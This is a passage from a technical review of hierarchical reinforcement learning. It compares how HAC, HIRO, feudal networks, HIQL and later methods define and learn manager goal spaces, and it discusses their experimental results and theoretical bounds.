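| Manager's first choice, hindsight action and goal | *s*₀ | *s*₁ | *s*₁ | *s*₅ | −1 |
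| Manager's last choice, hindsight action and goal | *s*₄ | *s*₅ | *s*₅ | *s*₅ | 0 |

After one failed episode, the worker has learned something about how to reach *s*₁, and the manager has learned a chain of goals that leads to *s*₅. If the robot has to go near *s*₅ in a later episode, the manager can use that chain as part of its plan.

The hindsight records contain nothing about goals too far away for the worker to reach in *H* steps, so HAC also tests some goals and penalises the manager when the worker misses them.

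Levy, Platt and Saenko (2018) show in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* why learning several levels at once can save time. In their example, an agent has to move from the first to the last of five squares in a row. They assume that it always moves to the right and that each of the manager's goals covers at most two moves. In the first episode, an agent without a hierarchy learns only the value of the final move, from square 4 to square 5. Each later episode extends this knowledge back by one square, so the agent needs four episodes to learn the values of all four moves.

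The hierarchical agent learns more from the same moves. In the first episode, the manager learns that square 5 is a good goal from square 3, while the worker learns several single moves. In the second, the manager learns to choose square 3 from square 1 and the worker learns the remaining moves, so the agent needs only two episodes. Levy and colleagues also ran 50 trials on a row of nine squares without these assumptions. A three-level agent reached nearly 100% success after three episodes, compared with eight for the agent without a hierarchy.

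### Two answers to a changing worker

HIRO and hierarchical actor-critic (HAC) both relabel the manager's goals in stored experience. HAC replaces the goal with the state the worker reached, as if the worker always succeeded. HIRO chooses the candidate goal that best explains the recorded actions under the worker's current policy. Suppose a simulated ant starts at (2, 3), the manager sets the target (6, 3), and the ant ends up at (3, 7). HAC stores (3, 7) as the manager's choice. If the current worker tends to veer left, HIRO might store (5, 6), even though the ant never reached it.

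HIRO's manager can therefore learn to set the goal (5, 6) to get this particular worker to (3, 7), using the goal as a label for a behaviour. In HAC's hindsight records, a goal is always a state to reach.

HAC's approach also takes less computation. It rewrites a record once, before storing it, and the new record stays valid because it does not depend on how good the worker is. HIRO's relabeled goals fit only the current worker, so they have to be updated as the worker changes. Kreidieh and colleagues note that HIRO relabels goals at every training update of the manager, which they identify as a likely reason it ran more slowly than their own method.

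Levy and colleagues argue that HIRO's manager may be unable to learn much until the worker's behavior stabilizes. A HAC manager can start planning earlier because its training data are recorded as if the worker were already capable, but its plans may require movements the worker cannot yet make. On HIRO's harder navigation tasks, however, training the manager and worker together worked better than training the manager with an already trained worker, which suggests that the manager does not always need to wait.

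The HIRO and HAC papers disagree about whether HAC addressed non-stationarity. Nachum and colleagues wrote that the HAC paper first posted in 2017 ignored it. By May 2018, Levy and colleagues were saying that all levels could learn at once because of hindsight actions, which they then called "action replay".

### What two and three levels gained

Levy and colleagues compared agents with one, two and three levels on grid worlds and four simulated-robot tasks: balancing an inverted pendulum, reaching with a UR5 robot arm, walking an ant to a target in an open space, and walking it through four rooms. The grid-world results are averages over 50 trials, and the simulated-robot results are averages over at least seven. Agents with more levels did better on every task.

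The one-level agents also used Hindsight Experience Replay, so hindsight goals alone cannot explain HAC's advantage over them. The comparison is therefore fairly good evidence that the hierarchy itself helps. The benefit of a third level is a little less certain. In the May 2018 experiments, Levy and colleagues found that adding one helped on six of seven tasks.

Many of these tasks were also easier to explore than they might appear. McClinton, Levy and Konidaris (2021) explain in *HAC Explore* that the original experiments started episodes all over the state space. Some episodes therefore began close to the target, and the agent could learn the last part of the route before it had to find the whole route. McClinton et al. call this a "hand-crafted curriculum" and point out that it works only if the experimenter can place the robot anywhere.

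McClinton and colleagues removed this help and tested four-level HAC agents, with 5 to 10 trials per task. HAC learned well in a four-room task that took about 125 actions and needed little exploration. When the ant started in the centre of an open field more than 300 times the area of the original, with targets in the corners, HAC never got far from the starting area. It also failed in a long spiral maze. Adding a reward for reaching rarely visited places allowed the agent to solve both tasks, each of which took over 1,000 actions. HAC can divide up a long route once the agent has some experience of the target, but it gives the agent no particular incentive to search for it.

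### HAC against HIRO

Levy and colleagues compared two-level HAC with HIRO on the pendulum, the robot arm and the open-space ant task, and HAC did much better on all three. They do not give a separate number of trials for this comparison.

The two systems differ in too many ways for this result to show which relabelling method is better. HIRO did not use hindsight goals at either level, and Levy and colleagues say this makes it less efficient when rewards are sparse, but in HIRO's own navigation tasks the manager received a graded reward at every step. McClinton and colleagues suggest that relabelling partly explains the gap, because HIRO does not always replace the original goal with the state the agent reached, though either difference could have produced it.

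Adding hindsight goals to HIRO might not have closed the gap. Nachum and colleagues tried a similar technique on HIRO's worker, relabelling its experience with randomly sampled goals. The worker learned faster at first, but its performance soon levelled off. They suggest this happened because the worker had to learn to reach almost any conceivable goal, including many the manager would never set.

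To make the two systems more alike before comparing them, Kreidieh and colleagues gave HAC relative goals, replaced its all-or-nothing worker reward with HIRO's distance reward, and trained both systems with TD3. They ran each method ten times on a task with a graded reward, in which a two-legged robot dribbles a football to a target. HIRO learned slowly, and HAC did not solve the task. This reverses the earlier ranking, though on a single task and with a modified HAC. Sparse rewards and favourable starting positions may therefore explain much of HAC's lead in the original comparison.

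### How raw are the goals?

Neither system simply uses whatever the agent observes. HIRO's ant goals leave out velocities, and each remaining variable has a limited range. Nachum and colleagues chose the ranges for floor position, height and torso orientation themselves, and took those for the limb angles from the file that defines the simulated robot. Kreidieh and colleagues write out the resulting goal space, which has 15 numbers:

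| Part of the goal | Numbers | Largest change the manager can request |
|---|---|---|
| Floor position (*x*, *y*) | 2 | ±10 |
| Height (*z*) | 1 | ±0.5 |
| Orientation of the torso | 4 | ±1 |
| Leg joints | 8 | ±0.5 for four, ±0.3 for the others |

These ranges strongly affect what the worker learns, because its reward combines all 15 differences into one distance. The floor coordinates *x* and *y* are only two of the 15 numbers, but with their hand-set range of ±10 they account for about 97% of the squared distance when the manager sets every number to its limit. A worker that covered the whole floor distance and changed nothing else would then raise its reward from about −14.3 to −2.4. HIRO's manager can specify a full pose, but for distant goals the worker earns most of its reward by going to the right place.

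Using HIRO's approach on a different robot, a two-legged football player, required new goals and a new reward. Kreidieh and colleagues limited the goals to 14 numbers describing the positions of the feet and the body's height, pose and, this time, velocity. The episode ended when the robot fell, so with a reward of minus the distance to the goal, falling early could spare the worker many steps of negative reward. They added a constant equal to the largest possible distance, which made staying upright worthwhile.

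Later work has often used only part of the state as the goal. *Adjacency constraint for efficient hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2021) used only the ant's *x* and *y* coordinates and, for robot arms, only the gripper's *x*, *y* and *z* position. These chosen-coordinate goals rely on the designer knowing which part of the state matters.

HAC's goals cover the whole state by definition, but Levy and colleagues do not list the variables that made up the goals in each robot task. McClinton and colleagues describe a goal space more loosely, as either the full state or a function of it, such as certain dimensions. HAC also uses hand-set thresholds to decide whether the worker has reached a goal. An untrained worker will almost never meet a very tight threshold, while a very loose one lets the worker stop well short of where the manager needs it. Separate thresholds for position and speed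 would determine how much each one matters, much as the ranges do in HIRO.

HAC handles non-stationarity less well when goals include only some of the state's coordinates. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals* (Gürtler, Büchler and Martius, 2021) proved that hindsight actions make the manager's data stationary if the goal space is the full state. The stored choice is then identical to the next state, so the same choice always has the same result. With a smaller goal space, the stored choice specifies only part of the next state. If goals contain only *x* and *y*, a clumsy worker may arrive at (5, 0) on its back and a skilled one on its feet, and HAC will store the same choice for both.

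Moving objects make this worse. Suppose the manager wants the ant to step onto a moving platform that passes (5, 0). Early in training, the worker takes 20 steps to get there and misses the platform. Later it takes 8 and arrives in time. Both records list (5, 0) as the goal, but the platform is in a different place in each. Using the full state as the goal would remove the ambiguity, but every goal would have to specify a platform position, which the ant cannot control. The manager would need to predict the platform's movement to set a feasible goal.

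Gürtler and colleagues kept the smaller goal space and added a time to each goal, so the manager specifies where the agent should be and when. The worker stays in control until that time, even if it could arrive sooner, so getting faster no longer changes how far the platform has moved by the time the worker finishes. Their system learned three tasks with moving elements on which an existing method failed to find a stable solution, and it was competitive on four standard tasks. HIRO's fixed goal interval also keeps the duration constant, but its manager cannot choose a different duration when timing matters. The guarantee for timed goals holds only while the agent does not affect the moving objects. When a racket is about to hit a ball, for example, the manager has to learn to time its goals around the contact.

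## How much performance did a learned goal space cost in direct comparisons?

Nachum and colleagues could choose HIRO's goal space from variables that the simulator already supplied. They also tested a version that had to learn its goal space with a neural network. That version failed almost completely, and the ant never learned to reach the target in any of the three navigation tasks. This is direct evidence against one kind of learned goal space, but the two versions differed in more than their goals, and the raw-state version had advantages that many robots would lack.

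### Feudal parts inside HIRO

Nachum and colleagues wanted to compare HIRO with feudal networks, whose official code was not available at the time, so they rebuilt the main ideas inside HIRO. They identified four: the learned goal space, the cosine reward, the transition policy gradient and the dilated LSTM. They left out the LSTM because the ant's observations are short lists of numbers that describe its situation fully, which makes memory less important. They made the other three changes one at a time and then all together:

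- **Learned goal space.** A network with two hidden layers encodes each observation. The manager asks for a change in the encoded state, and the worker's reward depends on that change.
- **Cosine reward.** The goals stay in the raw state, but the worker earns reward for moving in the goal's direction, as in a feudal network.
- **Transition gradient.** HIRO normally relabels an old record with the best of ten candidate goals. This version instead draws a single goal from a narrow bell curve centred on the change that occurred. The idea is to imitate the feudal assumption that the worker moves roughly where the manager points.

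Each figure below is the average score of the best policies from ten runs of ten million steps. The Ant Gather score is the number of apples collected minus the number of bombs. The other scores are success rates, where success means ending the episode within five units of the target.

| Version | Ant Gather | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 ± 1.49 | 99% ± 1 | 92% ± 4 | 66% ± 7 |
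| With learned goal space | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With transition gradient | 0.41 ± 0.06 | 0% | 56% ± 39 | 1% ± 2 |
| With cosine reward | 0.85 ± 1.17 | 16% ± 33 | 6% ± 17 | 7% ± 22 |
| With all three | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper labels the ± figures as standard errors, but some are too large for that. The standard error of ten success rates averaging 56% cannot exceed about 17 points, so the reported 39 is probably the standard deviation between runs. If the other ± figures are also standard deviations, the cosine reward's 7% ± 22 on Ant Fall would result if one run reached 70% and the other nine stayed at zero. The cosine version may therefore have learned each task in only one or two of its ten runs.

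The version with the learned goal space apparently never scored above zero. Nachum and colleagues evaluated the policies every 50,000 steps, about 200 times per run, and the best scores still averaged zero.

A score of zero does not show how bad the goal space was, though, because a mediocre goal space and a useless one could both have scored zero. Methods from 2018 tended to either solve the navigation tasks or fail almost every attempt. SNN4HRL, which trains a set of walking skills and then a manager to choose among them, and VIME, an exploration method without a hierarchy, each succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on any of these tasks.

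Ant Gather is more informative because an agent can do moderately well there. SNN4HRL scored 1.92 and VIME 1.42, while HIRO scored 3.02 with raw-state goals and 0.03 with a learned goal space, about what an ant would score by standing still. Small differences on this task mean little because scores depend heavily on the implementation. In the later reimplementation by Kreidieh and colleagues, a plain hierarchy with HIRO's goals and no relabelling scored 3.04, about the same as the original HIRO with relabelling. But the drop from 3.02 to 0.03 occurred within one codebase and is too large to attribute to implementation details.

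### Was it the representation?

Of the three single changes, switching to a learned goal space reduced performance the most. The other two also greatly reduced performance, even though they kept raw-state goals, so raw-state goals alone were not enough to make the hierarchy work.

One likely problem with the cosine reward is that it gave the worker no incentive to move quickly. The original feudal network compensated by also giving the worker the task reward, but Nachum and colleagues do not list that reward among the feudal components they copied, and HIRO's worker normally learns from the goals alone. The manager also could no longer specify how far the ant should go, because the cosine ignores the length of the goal vector.

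The transition gradient is harder to interpret. It failed completely in the maze, where HIRO had done quite well with no correction for old experience, so it seems to have hurt performance there. Yet it averaged 56% on Ant Push, one of the tasks where HIRO's own correction mattered most. It also only loosely copies the feudal rule, because it changes the goal in a stored record and leaves the rest to HIRO's usual off-policy learning.

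Nachum and colleagues attribute the learned space's failure to the worker's lack of an early signal. This is plausible and fits the lack of any progress on Ant Gather, but it can't fully explain the results in the table. The worker with the cosine reward received a signal in fixed, observed coordinates from the first step, and it still usually failed. An early signal may be necessary, but it also has to reward the kind of movement the task needs.

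### Handicaps of the learned version

The version that changed only the representation still changed both the goal space and the policies' inputs, because both policies received the encoded observation in place of the original one. If the encoder lost detail about the ant's joint angles, the worker would have had trouble walking towards any goal, however well the manager chose it. A cleaner test would give both policies the original observations and use the encoder only for goals.

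The encoder's inputs included the ant's *x* and *y* position. It could have passed these through unchanged, giving the manager a goal space much like HIRO's. Training therefore failed to find a good goal space that was available.

Nachum and colleagues describe no separate training objective for the encoder. If it learned only through the training of the two policies and their critics, nothing directly required it to give distant places different codes. It could have ended up giving every state nearly the same code, which would make the worker's reward easy to predict but useless for directing the worker. The original feudal encoder had no separate objective either, and Klissarov and colleagues class feudal methods among those that learn behaviour directly from the environment's reward. But Vezhnevets and colleagues trained their worker partly on that reward, so their encoder received a more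 direct signal about what mattered in the game.

HIRO's replay buffer adds another difficulty, because stored goals and rewards go out of date when the encoder changes, unless the system recomputes them. The worker keeps its last 200,000 transitions and trains after every step, so a transition can stay in the buffer through 200,000 updates. HIRO's relabelling was designed for a changing worker and does not by itself solve this problem. The original feudal networks avoided it by learning only from recent experience.

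These differences make the bottom row of the table a weak test of feudal networks as Vezhnevets and colleagues designed them. It tests some of their ideas under off-policy learning, on tasks quite unlike the video games where feudal networks had worked. However, Nachum and colleagues report that they searched extensively over the baselines' settings, so one unlucky choice probably doesn't explain the poor result.

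### A feudal network in 2025

Carta and colleagues later built a reimplementation closer to the original feudal network, as a baseline for HERAKLES, their system with a language model as manager. They kept the dilated LSTM, the cosine reward and the transition policy gradient. They used the same goal interval and manager discount as the 2017 work on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and gave the intrinsic reward a weight of 0.5.

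The test was a version of Crafter with 17 tasks, from walking to a tree to collecting a diamond. Carta and colleagues removed enemies and the need for food so that the results would depend more on combining skills. They used five random seeds and measured success in 40 new worlds after the 250,000 training steps. The overall score is a geometric mean that gives extra weight to rare successes:

score = exp( average of ln(1 + success rate in %) ) − 1.

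| System | How it acts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feudal network | Manager sets latent directions | 7.8 |
| POAD | Language model chooses single actions | 23.6 |
| BOSS | Frozen language model chains skills | 27.6 |
| HERAKLES | Language model sets goals in words | 39.1 |

The formula exaggerates the gaps. An agent that always completed 8 of the 17 tasks and never the others would score 7.8, and one that did the same with 13 would score about 33. HERAKLES scored five times as high as the feudal network, but that difference is equivalent to always completing between five and six more tasks.

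Here too, the stronger system, HERAKLES, had advantages over the feudal network and its latent goals beyond its language model's prior knowledge. Its manager reads a written description of the scene, including the player's coordinates, nearby objects and inventory, and its goals come from a list of tasks that people had already named. Training HERAKLES took 200 hours on four H100 processors, while training the feudal network took 20 hours on a single older V100.

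In the experiment, a latent goal space learned from scratch did poorly with little experience, which agrees with the HIRO results. None of the systems used raw-state goals, so the experiment doesn't show whether those would have done better. A goal in Crafter's raw state would have to be a target image or a set of values for the map and inventory, and a manager might not be able to learn to choose those in 250,000 steps either.

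### Taking away the robot's position

Raw-state goals also have a weakness when the robot's position is unavailable. In *Sub-Policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Florensa and colleagues (2019) ran HIRO's published code on Ant Gather with and without the ant's true *x*,*y* position, and found that access to the position was critical to HIRO's success.

Without *x* and *y*, HIRO's goals cover only height, orientation and joint angles. The manager can set a goal for the ant to turn or bend its legs, but not to move four units east. A worker could meet every goal perfectly while staying in the same spot. The manager might still learn that certain poses happen to make the worker walk, but the worker's reward doesn't encourage walking.

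Li and colleagues did not give their agents their position, which a robot without a positioning system might also lack. The ant sensed its own body and the distance to the nearest apple and the nearest bomb in each of ten directions. This was enough to learn the task. A single policy scored 2.25, and their own hierarchical method, HiPPO, scored 3.84 with a fixed interval between manager decisions. HiPPO needs no goal space because its manager chooses among six sub-policies that all learn from the task reward. These scores are not comparable with HIRO's original 3.02, because episodes lasted up to 5,000 steps instead of 500.

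The comparison is limited because it covers only one task and comes from a paper promoting a rival method. Removing the position also hid it from both policies, so the missing goals may explain only part of the loss. But the other agents succeeded, so the task itself does not require position, and the comparison used the published code, which makes a faulty copy of HIRO less likely. In their related-work discussion, Li and colleagues argue more generally that goal-reaching workers suit tasks that consist of reaching states and are more limited elsewhere.

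Hafner and colleagues similarly list the help that earlier systems received in the maze. They report that HIRO was given the positions of the robot and the target, a reward at every step for being closer to the target, and practice on randomly placed targets. Some of those targets were close to the start, so the agent could succeed at short trips before it had to complete the full route. Nachum and colleagues' second 2018 paper replaced the robot's position with a 5-by-5-pixel overhead view, but kept the step-by-step reward and the random practice targets.

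The practice targets cannot explain HIRO's success on Ant Push and Ant Fall, where the target never moved. All three navigation tasks used the distance reward, which depends on the ant's floor position, plus its height in Ant Fall. HIRO's manager sets goals in the same coordinates, so the designers had in effect given it the variables that define success.

The learned version received the same observations and task reward as the raw-state version, but it had to learn which inputs mattered while the manager and worker policies were still learning. The raw-state version started with coordinates that already suited the tasks. The 2018 table therefore compares those coordinates with a small encoder trained from scratch in the same run.

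### Good coordinates and altered ones

Such coordinates are harder to choose when a robot has to do more than travel. *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* (2021) tested several fixed sets of body features as goals for a simulated humanoid. Each set also included the torso's rotation. After 50 million samples, the best set differed significantly from task to task, as it had for a simpler walking robot, so any single set would have been a poor choice for some of the humanoid's tasks. The paper's own method, HSD-3, does not commit to a single set, and it beat the best one on Limbo and HurdlesLimbo.

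Another way to estimate how much a learned goal space reduces performance is to degrade a good space deliberately. Dwiel, Candadai and colleagues (2019) did this in *Hierarchical Policy Learning is Sensitive to Goal Space Design*, starting with ground-truth goal spaces, which contain the variables the task requires. Neither rotating the space nor adding noise affected learning, but adding unnecessary variables significantly impaired it.

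The result for rotation makes sense if the worker's reward is a straight-line distance. Rotating the floor coordinates by 45 degrees changes a goal of (4, 0) to about (2.8, 2.8). Neither axis points east anymore, but all distances stay the same, so the worker earns the same rewards. A goal space can therefore work as well as *x* and *y* even if its axes have no recognizable meaning.

Unnecessary variables are a more serious risk for an encoder, since it may keep whatever its inputs contain. Raw-state goals carry this risk too. HIRO's include eight joint angles that matter little for crossing a room, although the wide range for floor position probably limits the harm. Dwiel and colleagues altered good goal spaces by hand, so their tests do not show that training will find one. Unfamiliar axes alone did no harm in those tests, which suggests that the 2018 failure came from what the encoder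 kept or lost and how it changed during training. Hafner and colleagues later trained an ant to solve mazes with latent goals, using a camera on its body and no position readings.

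## What must a goal space preserve for the hierarchy to lose little?

The encoder that failed inside HIRO had no training objective of its own. In their second 2018 paper, Nachum and colleagues worked out what an encoder must preserve for a hierarchy to perform almost as well as an unrestricted policy, and turned the answer into a training objective. Researchers who train hierarchies from fixed datasets have since found that a goal space must also let the worker tell which way to go, which it can fail to do even if it preserves the distance to every goal.

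### Goals as names for behaviours

Nachum and colleagues (2018) formalise the idea of a goal as a label for a behaviour. Given a state *s* and a goal *g*, an ideal worker follows the *c*-step policy Ψ(*s*, *g*) that keeps the agent closest to *g*, as measured by the goal map *f*. Changing *f* changes the distances, so it changes what the worker does for each goal and which behaviours the manager can trigger.

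Some behaviours may correspond to no goal at all, such as standing upright when goals contain only floor position. To measure this kind of loss, Nachum and colleagues compare two perfect managers that both decide every *c* steps. One can pick any *c*-step behaviour directly. The other can only pick a goal, and gets the behaviour Ψ(*s*, *g*). The sub-optimality of Ψ is the largest gap between their expected returns from any starting state:

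SubOpt(Ψ) = max over *s* of [ *V*(*s*) with free choice − *V*(*s*) with goals ].

Both managers and the worker are ideal, so the gap measures only what the goal space rules out, not how hard the goal space is to learn or use.

### How loose is the bound?

In the simplest case, *c* is 1 and the manager sets a goal at every step. Suppose that for every state and action, some goal makes the worker take an action with nearly the same effect. The theorem compares the two distributions over next states by their total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If that distance is never more than ε, then

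SubOpt(Ψ) ≤ *C*ε, with *C* = 2γ*R*max / (1 − γ)².

Here γ is the discount factor and *R*max is the largest absolute reward in a single step. A goal only has to reproduce the effect of an action, so one goal can stand for two sets of torques that lead to the same next state. If every effect has a goal that reproduces it exactly, the goal space causes no loss.

For longer goal intervals, the theorem compares where the agent would be after each of the *c* steps, and ε becomes a weighted average of those distances. The constant simplifies to 2γ*R*max / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ*ᶜ*)]. With a discount of 0.99, the bounds are:

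| Goal interval | *C* | Largest loss allowed at ε = 0.01 | ε that limits the loss to 2 *R*max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 19,800 *R*max | 198 *R*max | About 0.0001 |
| 10 steps | About 2,071 *R*max | About 21 *R*max | About 0.001 |

With this discount, every return lies between −100 *R*max and 100 *R*max, so two values can differ by at most 200 *R*max. At *c* = 1, an error of one percentage point allows a loss of 198 *R*max, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

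The error in the ten-step bound is harder to keep small, so the bound may be much less tight than it looks. The goal space now needs a goal for every ten-step behaviour, including those that react to events along the way, and small mismatches can add up. If a mismatch of 0.01 can arise at each step, the total can reach about 0.096 by the tenth. That last step gets about 91% of the weight in the weighted average, so the bound returns to about 190 *R*max.

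The condition is stricter still in a deterministic environment. If two actions leave a leg even a millimetre apart, they lead to different states, and the total variation distance between the outcomes is 1. For a simulated ant, a goal made of two numbers could hardly reproduce every combination of eight joint torques exactly, so the bound gives no useful estimate of the loss.

It is useful as a guide to training because an encoder can reduce the mismatch between the effects the agent could produce and those that goals can trigger. As this mismatch goes to zero, the loss provably does too.

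### From the bound to a training objective

To reduce the mismatch, Nachum and colleagues train the encoder *f* together with a second network, the inverse goal model *h*. This network takes a starting state and the *c* actions that followed it, and outputs the goal that should trigger them. For a state *s*ₜ₊*k* that the agent reached within those *c* steps, the loss is essentially

*D*( *f*(*s*ₜ₊*k*), *h* ) + log of the average of exp( −*D*( *f*(*s̃*), *h* ) ).

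The first term pulls the code of the state the agent reached towards the predicted goal, and the second pushes the codes of random states *s̃* from the replay buffer away from that goal. Objectives of this form are called contrastive.

Suppose the reached state's code is at distance 1 from the predicted goal, and the codes of two random states are at distances 3 and 5. The loss is 1 + log(0.028), or about −2.6. If the encoder gave every state the same code, all three distances would be equal and the loss would rise to 0. The objective therefore penalises this collapse, which could have ruined the encoder inside HIRO.

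With only two numbers available, the encoder gains most by recording things that ten actions predictably change and that vary widely across the agent's experience. In a maze, that means the agent's position on the floor rather than the angle of a knee.

The worker's reward also needs a small change. It is still the negative distance to the goal, but with an added correction for how likely the reached state was under the worker's behaviour. With this reward, the proof connects the training objective to the bound. If the predicted distribution of future states differs from the true one by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most ε²/8, the loss in return is at most *C*ε. For ε = 0.01, the divergence can be at most 0.0000125.

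This guarantee does not apply to the trained system, because the theorem covers the worst case over all states and behaviours. Training instead averages over stored experience and represents each behaviour by its recorded actions.

### What worked online in 2018

Nachum and colleagues compared their encoder with five other goal spaces:

- the agent's *x*,*y* position, which they chose by hand and treated as the ideal;
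- the whole observation, with no encoding;
- a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an observation so that a decoder can reconstruct it;
- Embed to Control (E2C), which learns a space where actions have roughly linear effects;
- an end-to-end encoder, which learns only from the reinforcement learning objective.

The tasks included HIRO's maze, Ant Push and Ant Fall, and two in which the ant had to push a small block to a target. In some versions, a low-resolution overhead image replaced the ant's coordinates. Each method ran ten times for ten million steps, and the plots show the medians. Except in the simple mazes, where a point mass replaced the ant, only the paper's own encoder performed nearly as well as the hand-chosen *x*,*y* position, and most of the others made no progress.

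Preserving information is not enough, since the whole observation fails as a goal space even though it discards nothing. The bound gives no reason to expect a loss in this case, but the manager has to choose a value for every observed variable. Similarly, the VAE must reconstruct the entire observation, so it uses capacity on details such as joint velocities, which vary a lot but matter little to the task.

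HIRO's original goals cover only the positional variables. They did about as well as *x*,*y* position when the observations included coordinates, but much worse with images. They may have worked better than using the whole observation as the goal, which failed, partly because HIRO's hand-set ranges already made floor position dominate the worker's reward.

The encoder recovered something close to floor position even from data the agent collected under a random manager. An encoder trained in the maze also worked, without further training, in a reflected maze and in Ant Push. On a block-pushing task, the encoder's code gave more weight to the block's position than to the ant's. But success in every task depended on moving something to a place, which suits a two-number goal. Later online methods train their encoders on other signals, such as which features change slowly or how visited states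 connect in a graph.

### HIQL and learning from a fixed dataset

Much of the recent work on this question uses offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from recorded behaviour and cannot try anything new. The recordings contain no task reward. At test time, the agent must reach a given target state.

*HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) builds a manager–worker system for this setting around a single value function *V*(*s*, *g*), which estimates the return from state *s* when the goal is *g*. The reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches *g*, so the value reflects how many steps remain. Training penalises underestimates more than overestimates, which moves the value towards that of the best behaviour in the data.

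Both policies then learn by weighted imitation. From a recorded state *s*ₜ, the manager learns to output the state *k* steps later, with more weight on examples where that state has a much higher value than *s*ₜ for the final target. The worker learns to output the recorded action, with more weight where the next state has a higher value than *s*ₜ for the manager's goal. The worker's behaviour does not affect the manager's training data, so the non-stationarity seen in HIRO does not arise.

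Park and colleagues explain the benefit of the hierarchy with an agent that steps left or right along a line. The error in its value estimates grows in proportion to the distance from the target. With the target 100 steps away and a typical error of 10%, an agent that compares the values of the two neighbouring squares steps the wrong way about 44% of the time. If a manager first picks a square 10 steps away and the worker then steps towards it, the paper's formula gives an error rate of at most about 16%. The rate is lower because the manager compares squares that are further apart, whose values differ more, and the worker only needs values for a nearby goal. The calculation assumes that the errors in different values are independent, which may not hold for a smooth neural network.

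Lengthening the interval between goals reduces the number of decisions the manager must chain together but increases the number the worker must. Jawaid (2026), in *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking*, counts how many value estimates build on one another, assuming that each adds an error of at most ε. Over 1,000 steps, the error can reach 1,000ε without a hierarchy and 63ε with a hierarchy that uses the best interval, about 32 steps. Jawaid's system, HiQC, keeps HIQL's kind of latent goals but has the worker choose several actions at a time. Choosing five at a time lowers the maximum error to about 28ε. Some of a hierarchy's loss therefore does not come from its goal space, although Jawaid presents the model as intuition, not a guarantee.

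### Latent goals from the value function

HIQL's manager predicts a code for the future state so that it doesn't have to output whole images. Park and colleagues write the value function as *V*(*s*, *f*(*g*)) and use the output of *f*, an intermediate layer, as the goal. The encoder needs no training objective beyond the value function's.

They also prove that if the environment is deterministic and *f*(*g*) determines the optimal value from every state, then *f*(*g*) determines the best action. The worker could in principle look up the value of each state it can reach in one step and move to the best one. But in their experiments, they gave the encoder the current state as well as the goal, because this performed better.

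Park and colleagues tested HIQL with and without the encoder on nine datasets of state variables, with eight runs each. Without it, the manager predicted the full state. The scores are out of 100:

| Task | Latent goals | Full-state goals |
|---|---|---|
| Ant mazes, average of six datasets | 73 | 76 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen, "partial" data | 65 | 46 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen, "mixed" data | 68 | 37 |
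| CALVIN, another robot-arm task | 44 | 23 |

Learning the goal space made little difference in the mazes but helped considerably in the kitchen. The CALVIN result is less certain because scores with latent goals had a standard deviation of almost 40 across runs.

Full-state goals worked offline, although whole-observation goals had failed online in 2018. Two differences probably explain much of the change in outcome. HIQL's manager imitates states that occur in the data, so it doesn't have to search through arbitrary combinations of numbers. HIQL also measures the worker's progress with a learned value instead of a straight-line distance, so a large error in an unimportant joint angle need not count against the worker.

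Latent goals also allowed HIQL to work from images. In an ant maze where the agent had a camera image and readings from its own body but no global coordinates, HIQL scored between 46 and 81 on three datasets, ahead of every baseline.

### Knowing how far without knowing which way

Giving the encoder the current state as well as the goal makes a difference. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that a code computed from both can determine the value exactly and still be useless for choosing actions.

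Their counterexample is again an agent on a line. Suppose it stands at 5 and the goal is either 4 or 6. A code that records only the distance, |*s* − *g*|, equals 1 in both cases. The optimal value depends only on distance, so it can be predicted perfectly from this code. But one goal requires a step left and the other a step right, and a worker that sees only the number 1 has to guess. A code that records *s* − *g* would distinguish the two goals, since it equals 1 when the goal is 4 and −1 when the goal is 6.

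This is consistent with HIQL's proof, which covers encoders that take only the goal as input. Such an encoder must give each goal a single code that works from every state. Goals 4 and 6 have the same value from state 5, but from state 6, goal 4 is two steps away and goal 6 is already reached, so they cannot share a code. An encoder that also takes the current state as input can give both goals the same code when the agent is at 5, and HIQL's training objective does not prevent this.

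Goal-only codes have the opposite problem, since they may have to keep details that don't matter for control. Hyeon and colleagues prove that if the value is zero only when the state and goal are identical, a goal-only code that gives exact values must represent every goal differently. If two goals shared a code, the value at one when pursuing the other would be zero, so they would be the same goal.

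Hyeon and colleagues call a code *value-sufficient* if the state and the code together determine the optimal value. They call it *action-sufficient* if the full goal adds no information about the best action beyond what the state and the code provide. In the example on the line, with both goals equally likely, the distance code lacks exactly one bit, the choice between left and right. They also prove that training cannot make up for this missing information, because the worker never receives it.

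### Measuring the missing information

To test which property matters for success, Hyeon and colleagues built a small world in which they could calculate both exactly. An agent on a 4-by-4 grid picks up one of two cubes and puts it down on a target square. There are 4,352 states and 32 goals. The table lists four ways to encode a goal and the information each one lacks:

| What the code keeps | Missing information about value | Missing information about action |
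|---|---|---|
| Direction and distance, to the cube and from there to the target | 0 | 0 |
| Direction only | 0.99 | 0.0003 |
| Distance only | 0 | 0.08 |
| The optimal value itself | 0 | 0.23 |

They compared these codes and 2,000 randomly generated ones, giving the worker the best mixture of actions for each code. Success depended much more on how much action information a code was missing than on how much value information it was missing. The direction-only code tended to succeed even though it could not indicate distance. This fits the feudal idea that a direction can be enough for a worker, at least on a grid with no walls.

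For a more realistic test, they used OGBench, a standard set of offline goal-reaching tasks, in which a simulated arm moves cubes. They replaced the manager with a perfect one that supplied states from an optimal solution. Even then, a worker using HIQL's value-based code succeeded much less often than a worker trained jointly with its encoder. The value estimates were good and generally rose along the optimal solution, as they should. The problem was therefore the code the worker received rather than the manager's choices.

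### Training the encoder with the worker

Hyeon and colleagues feed the encoder's output, a code, to the worker and train both to predict the recorded actions, giving better actions more weight. If the worker's predictions are close to the best possible, the code must contain nearly all the information needed to predict the actions. The manager then learns to output this code.

They tested the change in a version of HIQL, averaging eight runs on state-based tasks and three on image-based tasks. The table gives success rates in percent, including those for the better of two methods without a hierarchy. Hyeon and colleagues reported results for full-state goals only on the first two tasks.

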